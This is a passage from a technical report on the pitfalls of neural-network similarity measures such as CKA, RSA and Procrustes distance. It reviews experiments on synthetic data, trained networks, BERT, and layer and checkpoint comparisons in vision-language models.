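A high similarity score did not guarantee that the synthetic data encoded the task variable. For the frontal eye field recordings, CKA and plain linear regression scores came close to 1 while decoding accuracy stayed below that of the real recording. Cloos and colleagues also reported the score at which decoding accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its level on the real data. For the prefrontal recordings, that score ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. Even for a single measure, the threshold for a good score depended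 on the recording, since an angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal data but the frontal eye field data required more than 0.8.

The order in which the noise acquired the recording's components explains this result. In a test with two components of equal variance, the noise acquired both at the same time under every measure. As Cloos and colleagues reduced the second component's variance, the noise acquired it only at very high scores under CKA and linear regression, but still acquired it early under angular Procrustes. The real recordings showed the same pattern. The curves barely changed when Cloos and colleagues replaced a recording with random Gaussian data whose components had the same variances, so the order depends mostly on the variances and hardly on anything specific to brains.

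Earlier sections used a representation with half its variance in one direction and 1% in each of 50 others. If noise replaces 25 of those 50 small directions, CKA is still 0.99, but NBS falls to 0.75. A task variable that depends on the missing directions would be lost, and an optimiser that stops at a CKA of 0.99 would not restore it.

Part of the gap between CKA and angular Procrustes, however, comes from the scale of the scores. Cloos and colleagues convert the Procrustes angle θ into a score of 1 − 2θ/π. If noise replaces one of the 50 small directions, CKA is 0.9996 and NBS is 0.99, but the angular Procrustes score is 0.91. The same conversion turns the CKA value into 0.98. The conversion spreads out scores near 1, so small components appear at lower scores. Cloos and colleagues also included an angular version of CKA, which was more sensitive to small components than ordinary CKA.

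In the search for attainable pairs of scores, a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but not the reverse. That search used a single recording, and the implication can't hold for all data. In the example with 100 equal shared directions and one new direction of variance 0.1, the angular Procrustes score is 0.80 and CKA is 0.71. With 1,000 equal shared directions, the angular Procrustes score is still 0.80, but CKA is 0.30. The implication probably holds when a few components dominate the recording, because a small amount of unshared variance then can't change CKA much.

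Cloos and colleagues also compared the dot recordings with recurrent networks trained on the same tasks. The measures gave different results about which networks were most similar to the recording, and even about whether the networks were more similar to it than a baseline in which each neuron followed its own average time course in every condition. This baseline contains no information about what the monkey saw or decided, so any similarity it has to the recording comes from a time course common to all conditions.

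These experiments show that a high similarity score does not guarantee that two datasets share the task variable. However, the optimiser could move every data point freely, which training a network does not allow, so a language model with a CKA of 0.99 might well contain the variable that the optimised noise lacked. The order in which components appear also depends partly on the optimiser. For some recordings, the task variable was easier to decode from the optimised data than from the recording itself, and this remains unexplained. Denoising the recording by removing its smallest components did not account for the difference.

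### An easy feature and a hard feature

Networks that learn by ordinary training show a related problem. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on vectors of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each vector held an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half held a hard feature, based on XOR, that no linear layer can. They compared the networks' last hidden layers using RSA with correlation distance and Pearson comparison. By this measure, networks that output both features closely resembled networks that output only the easy one.

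Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) examined the reason in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. In their main experiment, the easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is the parity of four other inputs, meaning whether an odd number of them are on. The remaining inputs are noise. The network has a separate output for each feature, and it learned to predict both perfectly on new data. The two features therefore have the same role in the last hidden layer, which is to determine one output each.

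*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an easy feature accounted for over 50% of a layer's variance and a hard feature for about 5%. The variance from the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

The 2024 experiments point to two causes of the gap. The first is that networks learn easy features before hard ones. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The second is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR of two inputs as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods use different intermediate features, so each network may spread its variance over a different set. To include all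 of these features, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every pattern of the relevant inputs (16 patterns for four inputs), not only by the final answer. This did not close the gap when the network learned both features together, but the gap disappeared when they also trained the hard feature first.

### Why the wrong networks look alike

The resemblance between networks that do both tasks and networks that do only the easy one follows from the CKA formula. Suppose a network that does both has 50% of its variance in the easy feature, 5% in the hard one, and 1% in each of 45 directions of its own. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a network trained on one task has 50% in its one feature and 1% in each of 50 directions of its own. CKA is then 0.98 between the two-task network and an easy-only network, but 0.10 between the two-task network and a hard-only one. Pearson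 RSA on squared distances would give nearly the same values, because all activation patterns have about the same length when each feature takes two values equally often.

Two effects combine to produce the 0.10. Both networks have the hard feature, but its share of the variance differs tenfold between them, which is reweighting. Only the two-task network has the easy feature, so that feature's variance is unshared.

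Lampinen and colleagues compared networks that each learned several easy features or several hard ones, with five networks for every combination. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard features were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs, so greater similarity did not mean that two networks computed the same features.

The formula for unshared variance on both sides suggests how this can happen. If two hard-task networks each have a CKA of 0.7 with the part they share, their CKA with each other is only 0.49, because the two factors multiply. A network that contained little besides the shared part would score about 0.7 with both, and an easy-task network on the same inputs may be close to such a network. In the 2024 experiments, a linear classifier could recover the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with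 at least 98% accuracy, so hard-task networks probably also retain much linear information about their inputs. Nobody has broken the scores down in this way, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

If this is right, the unshared variance in the hard-task networks includes the intermediate steps each network uses to reach the correct answer.

Hermann and Lampinen found a similar pattern in image classifiers, using pictures of objects that varied independently in shape, texture and colour. Two networks trained to recognise shape had an average RSA score of 0.624, compared with 0.408 for two trained to recognise texture, which is harder, and 0.619 for two untrained networks. The texture networks were therefore less similar to each other than untrained networks were, despite being trained on the same task. Networks trained on different tasks were less similar still, so RSA did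 reflect the task here, but its values would have been misleading without the other pairs for comparison.

Rare features also carry less variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on data in which, at each level of difficulty, one feature was present in half of the examples and another in a tenth. The networks learned all of the features, but the rarer ones explained less variance. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to rare features receiving fewer training updates, but part of the difference follows from the definition of variance. If a feature shifts the activations by the same amount whenever it is present, its variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs that contain it. That is 0.25 for a feature in half of the inputs, 0.09 for one in a tenth, and about 0.01 for one in a hundredth, such as a refusal that few prompts call for.

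The percentages from these networks should not be applied to language models, which have far more features and were not trained on two independent questions. Lampinen and colleagues did find similar tendencies in small Transformers, where a feature's variance also depended on its position in the output sequence and the number of values it could take, neither of which is related to the feature's importance.

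### Irrelevant features in a choice between models

Neuroscientists also use RSA to decide which of several sets of features best explains responses. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated that choice in *Is Representational Similarity Analysis Reliable?* Each stimulus had 20 features, ten of which influenced a single response, such as a reaction time. The true model contained those ten features, and a rival model replaced some of them. A method succeeded if it scored the true model above the rival, which guessing would achieve half the time.

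The first version of the paper concluded that regression is more accurate than RSA regardless of conditions. It had generated all responses as weighted sums of features, which is exactly what regression assumes. The revised simulations include responses generated from the geometry of the stimuli, and there is no overall winner. With 200 stimuli, half of the relevant features replaced and weighted-sum responses, regression chose correctly in 94.2% of runs and RSA in 91.6%, a difference that was not significant. With responses that depended on the geometry through an S-shaped curve, RSA was ahead by 99.0% to 95.9%. (All of these RSA figures are for correlation distance and Pearson comparison.)

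The irrelevant features are the most informative here because they are variance that the feature model has and the response lacks. The table shows the results when Gao and colleagues changed only these features and kept weighted-sum responses.

| Irrelevant features | Regression | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, with correlations of 0.2 among them | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| The same, plus 40 uncorrelated ones | 90.0% | 98.5% |
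| Ten, with correlations of 0.8 among them | 93.8% | 76.1% |

Regression hardly changed in the last row because it can give irrelevant features a weight near zero, whereas RSA uses all features without reweighting them. Ten features with a variance of 1 have a total variance of 10 whatever their correlations, but raising the correlations from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the variance of their largest principal component from 2.8 to 8.2. The squared norm ‖Σ_U‖², which determines how far unshared variance lowers CKA, rises from 13.6 to 67.6. This is the same effect of concentration as before, measured here by wrong choices instead of a lower score.

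The middle row is more surprising, since more unshared variance improved RSA. Correlation distance probably explains this improvement. The relevant features all have the same positive weight, so the response depends on their sum. Correlation distance first subtracts each stimulus's average over all features. With ten relevant features out of 20, this subtraction removes half of the squared length of the direction that determines the response. With 60 features in total, it removes a sixth.

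Gao and colleagues don't test this explanation, but two of their other results fit it. Rotating the features onto their principal components, which changes what gets averaged, improved correlation-distance RSA both in these simulations and on real data about how quickly people recognise English words. For the word data, they compared nine measures of word frequency, which largely agree with one another, with nine ratings of emotional tone. Regression ranked frequency higher in 99.0% of random samples of 50 words, and correlation-distance RSA did so in 72.8%. The rotation raised the RSA figure to 99.0%.

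Whitening, unlike rotation, gives every principal component the same variance. It did not change the regression results, because no invertible linear map of the predictors can. It made RSA less accurate than with the original features for every way of generating the responses. The Euclidean version fell close to chance when the responses came from the geometry of the stimuli, so that the variances carried information about the right answer. Whitening is therefore not a general solution to reweighting.

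Reweighting features can raise similarity scores across models without making it easier to tell which model is right. In simulations with many response channels, Gao and colleagues used regression to reweight the features before applying RSA. At low noise, this raised the true model's average score from 0.367 to 0.616, but it also raised the rival model's from 0.333 to 0.585. At higher noise, where model selection had room to improve, RSA identified the true model in 75.0% of runs without reweighting and 72.2% with it.

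These simulations used a known list of features and mostly Gaussian data. Researchers comparing two language models have no such list and cannot mark a feature as irrelevant in advance.

### A similarity measure as a training penalty

Training networks against a similarity measure is a demanding test of the measure, because optimisation will find any easy way to change the score. Qian and Pehlevan trained recurrent networks of 128 units on three tasks: adding up one of two noisy inputs according to a cue, remembering the sign of the last pulse on each of three channels, and holding an angle in memory. Networks trained on the same task normally reach the same solution. To find other solutions, they trained further networks with a penalty for resembling the first.

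The penalty measured how well the new network linearly predicted the reference, so the new network could not lower it by adding irrelevant activity, as it could with CKA (described in an earlier section). CCA would also have prevented this, but with slightly more computation.

Shrinking the old solution does little to avoid the penalty. The penalty includes a small constant for numerical stability, so directions with almost no variance barely affect it. But with batches of 32 trials and 100 time steps each, a direction's variance would have to fall to roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ before the constant made a large difference.

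Two networks that solve the same task must share the activity that drives their outputs. Qian and Pehlevan removed this activity from both networks before computing the penalty, because the penalty would otherwise have worked against the task.

The penalty produced different networks. Forty ordinary networks per task, with different random starting weights, predicted one another almost perfectly. The penalised networks predicted them much less well, and used oscillations instead of stable states to hold information. In the angle task, they still partly predicted the ordinary networks, but this disappeared once Qian and Pehlevan removed the activity that drives the output, so the two solutions were linearly related only through the activity the task required.

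The networks also behaved differently. The penalised networks usually did worse under the training conditions, but one of them did better on the hardest angle trials, which combined strong noise with a long delay. This is evidence that the low score reflected a real difference in how the networks did the task.

Low linear predictivity does not always mean that information is missing. In the first task, a linear decoder recovered the cue much less accurately from one penalised network than from the ordinary ones, but a nonlinear decoder recovered it well. The argument against CKA rests on a calculation. Qian and Pehlevan report no networks trained with a CKA penalty, so it is unknown how readily training would satisfy the penalty by adding activity that the other network lacks. Fine-tuning a language model normally involves no such penalty, but it may add such activity for other reasons, with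 the same effect on CKA.

### Variance and computational role

Given the variances, the formulas account well for the scores in these experiments. But no one could have predicted from the formulas that two features with the same role would differ tenfold in variance, or that the lower-variance feature would be fully functional.

Lampinen and colleagues checked the second point by intervening on the network. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations predicted with the feature present and with it absent, and added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every input without changing its answer about the other, except when they pushed extremely far along the hard feature's direction. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller push, as expected, because that feature accounts for 5% of the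 variance and the other for 50%, so its two values lie about a third as far apart.

When Lampinen and colleagues kept only a layer's two largest principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Because the added components have little variance, the difference between the two-component and four-component versions of the layer would hardly affect a CKA score.

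The easy feature does not always account for more variance. In residual networks, a common type of image classifier, shape accounted for the most variance when the networks learned to classify single objects, although colour was the easiest feature to learn. In small networks trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser, and moderate dropout (switching off random units during training), the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance by the end of training. The 2025 article describes the bias towards easy features as generally persisting across optimisers and dropout, which is fair for most settings but omits this exception. Two networks with the same features and the same accuracy could therefore get a low CKA because only one was trained with dropout.

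Variance does affect later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of a finished network, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Fine-tuning also builds on an existing representation, so a feature's variance in the base model may influence whether a fine-tuned model depends on it, even where variance is a poor indicator of which features the base model uses.

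## Interventions on trained networks

Researchers don't have a list of the features in a network trained on real data, but they can change the network in a known way and check whether the similarity score and the network's behaviour change together. Most of these experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used models that are small by current standards. The algebra still applies to newer models, but the percentages may differ.

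### Deleting principal components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021) deleted principal components from layers of the language model BERT, in order of increasing variance. At each step, they compared the reduced layer with the intact one and trained a linear probe (a linear classifier that reads the activations) to judge the sentiment of sentences.

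The threshold for a large distance was the distance between two networks trained from different random starting weights. A deletion counted as detectable once the measured distance between the original layer and the altered layer exceeded that threshold. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, where the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
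|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Deleting 97% of the components leaves only about 23 of 768. CKA reacts this late because it squares variances, as derived earlier. The intact layer is the reduced layer plus unshared variance in new directions, so CKA between them is the square root of the share of squared eigenvalues that remains, and NBS is the square root of the share of variance that remains. In the earlier example, where one direction has half the variance and 50 others have 1% each, deleting those 50 would leave CKA at 0.99 and NBS at 0.71. Ding and colleagues scale both representations to the same size first, so their Procrustes distance ranks pairs exactly as NBS does.

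Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of one layer's activations. Ordinary CCA can't detect a deletion, but the weighted version can if the first representation is the intact layer, because it sums over all of that layer's directions and counts each deleted one as a correlation of zero.

Projection-weighted CCA did badly on the opposite test, whether a measure ignores changes that shouldn't matter. Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their starting weights. According to projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA placed the two seventh layers closer to each other than to layer 4 or layer 10 of their own models. Procrustes distance placed them closer to each other only when the comparison was with layers four or five away in the same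 model.

The accuracies in the table are for a new probe, not for BERT itself. They show that low-variance components held information about sentiment that a linear classifier could use. Testing whether BERT uses this information in its later computation would require running the model on the reduced activations.

### Moving some of the inputs

CKA can stay high after a deletion removes information. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, produced the opposite error by shifting the activation patterns of some inputs, which gave a low CKA even though the useful information was intact.

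Take a copy of a representation X and add the same vector, with length c and direction v, to the patterns of a fraction f of the inputs. After centring, the copy is

Y = X + c · t vᵀ

where the column t has the entry 1 − f for each moved input and −f for each of the others. As c grows, the Gram matrix of Y approaches c² · ttᵀ. The factor c² appears in both the numerator and the divisor of CKA and cancels, which leaves

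CKA → ‖Xᵀt‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖t‖²)

The squared length of t is n · f(1 − f), and Xᵀt is n · f(1 − f) times the difference between the two groups' mean patterns in X. With Δ for the length of that difference, A for the total variance of X and d for its participation ratio, the limit becomes

CKA → (f(1 − f) · Δ² / A) · √d

The expression in brackets is the fraction of X's variance that lies between the two groups. It is very small for an arbitrary group. With 1,000 prompts, a participation ratio of 50 and randomly chosen prompts to move, the limit averages about 0.007. The result doesn't depend on the direction v, so the shift can be in any direction, including one that the next layer's weights ignore.

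Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from a second, non-overlapping cube 1.1 further along the first dimension. As they moved the second cube in a random direction, CKA between the original and shifted datasets soon fell below 0.2. The formulas give a CKA of about 0.47 after a shift of 5 and 0.22 after a shift of 10, approaching 0.11 as the shift grows. Shifts of 5 and 10 are not extreme, since two random points in the same cube are typically about 13 apart.

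In this report's terms, most of this effect is reweighting. The first dimension of X predicts 78% of the variation in which cube a point belongs to, so only 22% of the added variance is unshared. The moved copy also keeps nearly everything in X, because the shift affects only one of 1,000 directions.

The second test used a convolutional image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Davari and colleagues recorded the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 images and found the linear boundaries that best separated the classes, with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the activations of one class at a time in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. CKA between the original and moved activations fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy.

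Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much further, because shifting one input among n by a distance c adds a variance of only about c²/n. In a layer with ten equal directions and 10,000 images, the shift would have to be about 56 times the length of a typical activation pattern to lower CKA to 0.71. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few inputs dominated the later layers of very large image classifiers, but also say that many applications may never encounter some of these transformations.

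### Training towards a chosen score

Besides making those shifts by hand, Davari and colleagues retrained whole networks to produce chosen CKA scores between their layers. One term in the training objective kept the network's outputs close to the original's, and another pushed the scores towards the target. Whenever accuracy dropped too far during training, a rule gave the output term more weight.

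| Target for CKA between layers | Accuracy, convolutional network | Accuracy, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| High between first and last | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| High between all | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| Low between all | 85.4% | 85.2% |

The convolutional networks also kept their accuracy on images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, scoring 65.5% to 66.0%, compared with 66.0% originally. Davari and colleagues could make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a sword while losing at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Only the transformer with low CKA between all layers lost more, at 3.5 points. This may be because each transformer block adds its result to the previous block's output, so neighbouring layers have much in common by design.

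In the convolutional network trained for high CKA between all layers, part of one class had moved far away from everything else in the last hidden layer. The objective did not specify this subset shift, so it apparently emerged from optimising for high CKA. If the same images lie far from the rest in every layer, they create a dominant direction that all layers share, and CKA approaches 1 whatever the other directions contain.

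Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used CKA as a penalty between separate networks. The aim was to train an ensemble (a group of networks whose outputs or activations are combined) whose members learn different features from the same data. The first member trained normally. Each later member was penalized for high CKA with an earlier member, which was chosen at random for each batch. The CKA was averaged over several middle layers.

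The penalty improved transfer in an ensemble of image classifiers trained on small versions of the ImageNet photographs. A linear probe on the ensemble's combined activations classified a different image set, CIFAR-100, with 35.7% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for an ensemble trained without the penalty. The members trained with the penalty therefore seem to have learned features that ordinary training would have missed.

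The CKA penalty did not improve ensembles of language models. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The loss, which is lower when the next token is predicted better, was 7.68 for an ordinary ensemble and 7.69 with the penalty. Four variations, such as averaging the activations over tokens before computing CKA, gave losses between 7.69 and 7.72.

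CKA between the language models' activations fell, but CKA between their gradients, which measure how the prediction loss would change with each activation, stayed about as high as without the penalty. In the image classifiers, both fell. Yunis concludes from the gradients that the language models satisfied the penalty while their outputs remained very similar, though comparing the predicted probabilities would test this more directly. The unchanged loss of the ensemble gives some further support, since averaging usually helps when members make different errors.

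The result resembles Qian and Pehlevan's warning that a network can lower a CKA penalty by adding irrelevant activity. If later layers don't use a new direction, the loss has no gradient along it and the other gradients don't change, but the new direction's variance still lowers CKA. Yunis suggests that the models may instead have rearranged information among the tokens of a sequence. Either would explain why the activations differed more than the predictions. The image results show that a CKA penalty can also produce useful differences, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the measure.

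### Removing the similarity of the inputs

CKA can also be high when two networks have learned nothing in common. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct image labels, one trained on random labels, and an untrained one. The networks' early layers had high CKA with one another, although linear probes showed that these layers were not equally useful for classification.

A likely reason is that two similar images produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed a correction in 2022. They compute a third Gram matrix K₀ from the raw inputs, such as the pixels, and regress it out of each network's Gram matrix:

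K_corrected = K − αK₀, with α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ‖K₀‖²

This choice of α minimizes the remainder. The remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix has, so the method sets these to zero before computing CKA as usual. For RSA, it applies the same regression to distances and skips the eigenvalue step.

The correction works like a partial correlation. Let r be the CKA between two networks, and a and b the CKA of each network with the inputs. If we leave out the eigenvalue step, the corrected score is

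(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two random networks have a CKA of 0.99 with each other and with the inputs. Their corrected score is 0.50. Two trained networks with a CKA of 0.95 with each other but 0.90 with the inputs have a corrected score of 0.74. The correction reverses the order of the two pairs because the inputs account for almost everything the random networks have in common.

Cui and colleagues report a reversal of about this size in the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Two random networks had a CKA of 0.99 before the correction and 0.43 after it. For a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version, the scores were 0.95 and 0.72. These values come from only 20 images, so the bias described earlier may also have raised the uncorrected scores.

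The larger tests, which compared networks trained on two different image sets, support the same conclusion. They measured how often a pair scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. Averaged over the network's blocks, the proportion rose from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. The gain came from the early blocks. Beyond the fourth block, no pair scored clearly higher than the random pairs on any measure.

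In another test, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences, then compared each resulting model with the pretrained one on test sentences in the same language. They expected languages less like English to give lower similarity to the pretrained model, because English made up the largest part of the pretraining data. The rank correlation between CKA and language similarity was −0.23 before the correction and 0.72 after it. Each correlation is based on only four languages, so a different selection could easily change it. The uncorrected scores also came from four different sets of sentences, a problem that researchers partly avoid if they can run every model on the same inputs.

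The correction changes what CKA measures by removing the similarity among inputs that both networks preserve. The networks really share this variance, and removing it makes the remaining differences count for more. In the hypothetical trained pair, a shortfall of 0.05 from perfect similarity becomes 0.26. For the random pair, the remainder is only 2% of the Gram matrix's squared norm, so the corrected score describes a very small part of what the layers contain. Cui and colleagues expect ordinary and corrected CKA to lead to similar conclusions when all comparisons use one dataset, and they note that the input similarity is worth keeping in some neuroscience applications.

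### Comparing the measures with behaviour

Ding and colleagues also tested whether larger distances go with larger differences in behaviour across whole collections of networks. They took the most accurate representation in each collection as the reference. They then measured how far every other representation was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed, and computed the rank correlation between the two. The table gives results from five of these tests on BERT models. The last two used the same 100 models and differ only in the behaviour measured.

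| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes distance | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed of fine-tuning | Sentences that defeat word-overlap shortcuts | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
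| Seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA probably reacts to deletion even more weakly than the second row suggests. Within a single network, CKA falls steadily as components are deleted, so it ranks the deletions correctly however small the changes are. The ranking can fail only because the collection mixes ten networks with different starting weights, and differences between networks can outweigh the effect of a deletion.

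In the third row, all 100 models were fine-tunes of one pretrained BERT and did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on the difficult sentences ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. All three measures partly predicted these differences from activations on ordinary sentences alone. Some of the variation between random seeds was therefore functional, and a measure that ignored all of it would not have predicted the differences in accuracy.

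The results are much worse in the last two rows, and also for 100 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. For these classifiers, the correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was 0.060 for Procrustes distance and 0.041 for CKA. In a similar test by Cui and colleagues, their correction raised the correlation for CKA only from 0.139 to 0.145.

Later work confirms that Procrustes distance and CKA do well on coarser distinctions. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets, mostly using the last layer before the output. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, measured how closely the classifiers' predictions and errors agreed, and correlated this agreement with each similarity measure across pairs of models.

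| Measure | Correlation with agreement in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA (rank-based) | 0.53 |
| Linear regression, averaged over both directions | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Procrustes distance also separated trained from untrained models much better than CCA or regression did, with a score of 3.73 compared with 0.57 and 0.55. The score is roughly the gap between the groups in standard deviations. This separation may explain much of the table. Trained and untrained models behave very differently, so any measure that separates them will correlate with behaviour even if it can't distinguish one trained model from another. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied coarse distinctions and did not fully explore finer ones such as different starting weights. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints, or a base model with a lightly fine-tuned version, is closer to the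 fine distinctions on which all the measures did poorly in Ding and colleagues' tests.

The low value for regression also depends on how Bo and colleagues used it. They averaged the scores from both directions, and trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones well enough to make that average high. Averaging also hides which network has the unshared variance. In the refusal example, averaging the two R² values would give 0.82 for the fine-tune that gained a feature and 0.79 for the one that lost one.

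## Observed comparisons across layers, checkpoints and fine-tunes

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew what they had changed in a network. In most published comparisons, they instead run two layers, two checkpoints, or a base model and its fine-tune on the same inputs, get a CKA of perhaps 0.4, and have to work out whether the cause is lost features, added variance or reweighting. The variances of both representations and the regression scores in both directions would help distinguish these causes, but most of the studies below report only CKA.

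### One dimension in SmolVLM

Adjacent layers of a language model usually have a high CKA because each block adds to the previous one's output. But a single large direction can also produce a score near 1, as Yang, Rao and Chandra (2026) found in *HAWK* while working on speculative decoding. Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one, the drafter, guess several upcoming tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. Their drafter reads activations from several of the large model's layers, and they used CKA to choose layers that were not redundant.

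Comparing layers with CKA didn't work at first in SmolVLM-256M, a small vision-language model with 30 blocks. From block 11 onward, a single hidden dimension carried most of the variance, and CKA between any two adjacent blocks from 11 to 28 was 1.000. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the 32 highest-variance dimensions, the same 32 in every layer, before computing CKA.

CKA can be 1.000 here even if the next block loses, gains or reweights almost any feature outside the dominant dimension. The layers have 576 units. Suppose one unit holds two-thirds of the variance in both blocks, and the other 575 share the rest equally. The formula for a dominant common direction then gives a CKA that rounds to 1.000, even if those 575 units have nothing in common with their counterparts in the next block.

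After the removal, the later layers still looked similar, but no longer identical. Blocks 11 to 22 had an average CKA of 0.965 with block 18, counting block 18 itself, and blocks 23 to 28 had an average of 0.943 with block 25. These differences were large enough for the selection procedure to work. The procedure stops adding layers when another one would raise the average by no more than 0.008, so with scores of 1.000 it would probably have stopped after one layer.

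Some evidence suggests that the corrected scores are useful. The drafter produced 3.24 tokens per check with layers chosen by CKA and 3.17 with evenly spaced layers. The gain is small, and the CKA set had ten layers while the evenly spaced set had nine.

The 32 removed units are only 6% of the layer but hold most of its variance, so the new scores describe only what is left. The method also relies on the dominant direction coinciding with a single unit. If that direction had been spread over all 576 units, deleting 32 of them would have left most of it in place, whereas deleting the first principal component would work in either case. Even after the removal, the procedure that divides the model into regions put a boundary between blocks 10 and 11, where the dominant dimension appears. The rest of the representation may change there too, or part of the dominant signal may have survived in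 other units. It is hard to tell which, because Yang and colleagues report no spectra and don't say exactly how much variance the dimension carried.

The dimension responsible must have varied between tokens, because centring would have removed a value that was the same on every token, however large. A spike on very few tokens would be enough. The SmolVLM comparison used 6,438 text tokens from 48 conversations. If one unit spiked on one token per conversation, and every other unit had a variance of 1, the spike would need a height of about 400 for that unit to account for two-thirds of the total variance.

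### Blocks of similar layers

Dominant inputs had already made CKA scores for image classifiers confusing. Very large networks were found to contain long runs of layers with high CKA, which appeared as bright blocks in a grid of layer-by-layer scores. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the blocks to a small group of images that shared a simple property, such as background colour, and dominated the first principal component of every layer in the block. Without that explanation, a block could be taken as a sign that its layers did little. The dominant images varied with the random seed, so two networks could each have a block while the layers in one block bore little resemblance to those in the other.

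Yang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by leaving out image tokens. A single image gives SmolVLM hundreds of nearly identical rows, which would have dominated the scores.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger vision-language model, CKA between blocks 2 and 3 was surprisingly low at 0.10, while every adjacent pair from block 3 to block 26 scored at least 0.95. Block 3 could cause this drop by adding one high-variance direction, without replacing the existing representation. Suppose block 2's output has 100 directions of equal variance, and block 3 keeps them all and adds a new direction with as much variance as the other 100 combined. CKA is then 0.10, although a linear map could recover block 2's output perfectly from block 3's. If later blocks keep the new direction, their scores with one another will be high, as they were here.

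Removing 32 dimensions makes this explanation less likely, but Qwen's layers have thousands of units, and a direction spread over many of them would remain after the removal. Without the variances of blocks 2 and 3, the published scores can't rule out loss, gain or reweighting.

### Steady growth that looks like a sudden change

One of the original purposes of these measures was to follow a network through training. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare each layer during training with its final state, and concluded that layers near the input settle first. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) recommended using intermediate checkpoints to find when the internal causes of a change in behaviour first emerge, but CKA can be misleading about when this happens.

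A hypothetical layer has 100 directions, each with a variance of 0.01, that do not change during training. It also gains one new direction, whose amplitude grows by the same amount from each checkpoint to the next.

| Checkpoint | Variance of the new direction | CKA with checkpoint 0 | CKA with previous checkpoint | CKA with checkpoint 10 | NBS with checkpoint 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.20 | 0.995 |
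| 2 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

CKA with the start of training falls fastest around checkpoint 3, and CKA with the previous checkpoint is lowest there, although nothing special happens at that checkpoint. A researcher could easily report this as a phase transition. The drop occurs where the new direction's variance is similar to ‖Σ_S‖, which is 0.1 here. If the same total variance were in only four shared directions, ‖Σ_S‖ would be 0.5 and the drop would come around checkpoint 7. NBS declines more evenly because it depends only on total variances.

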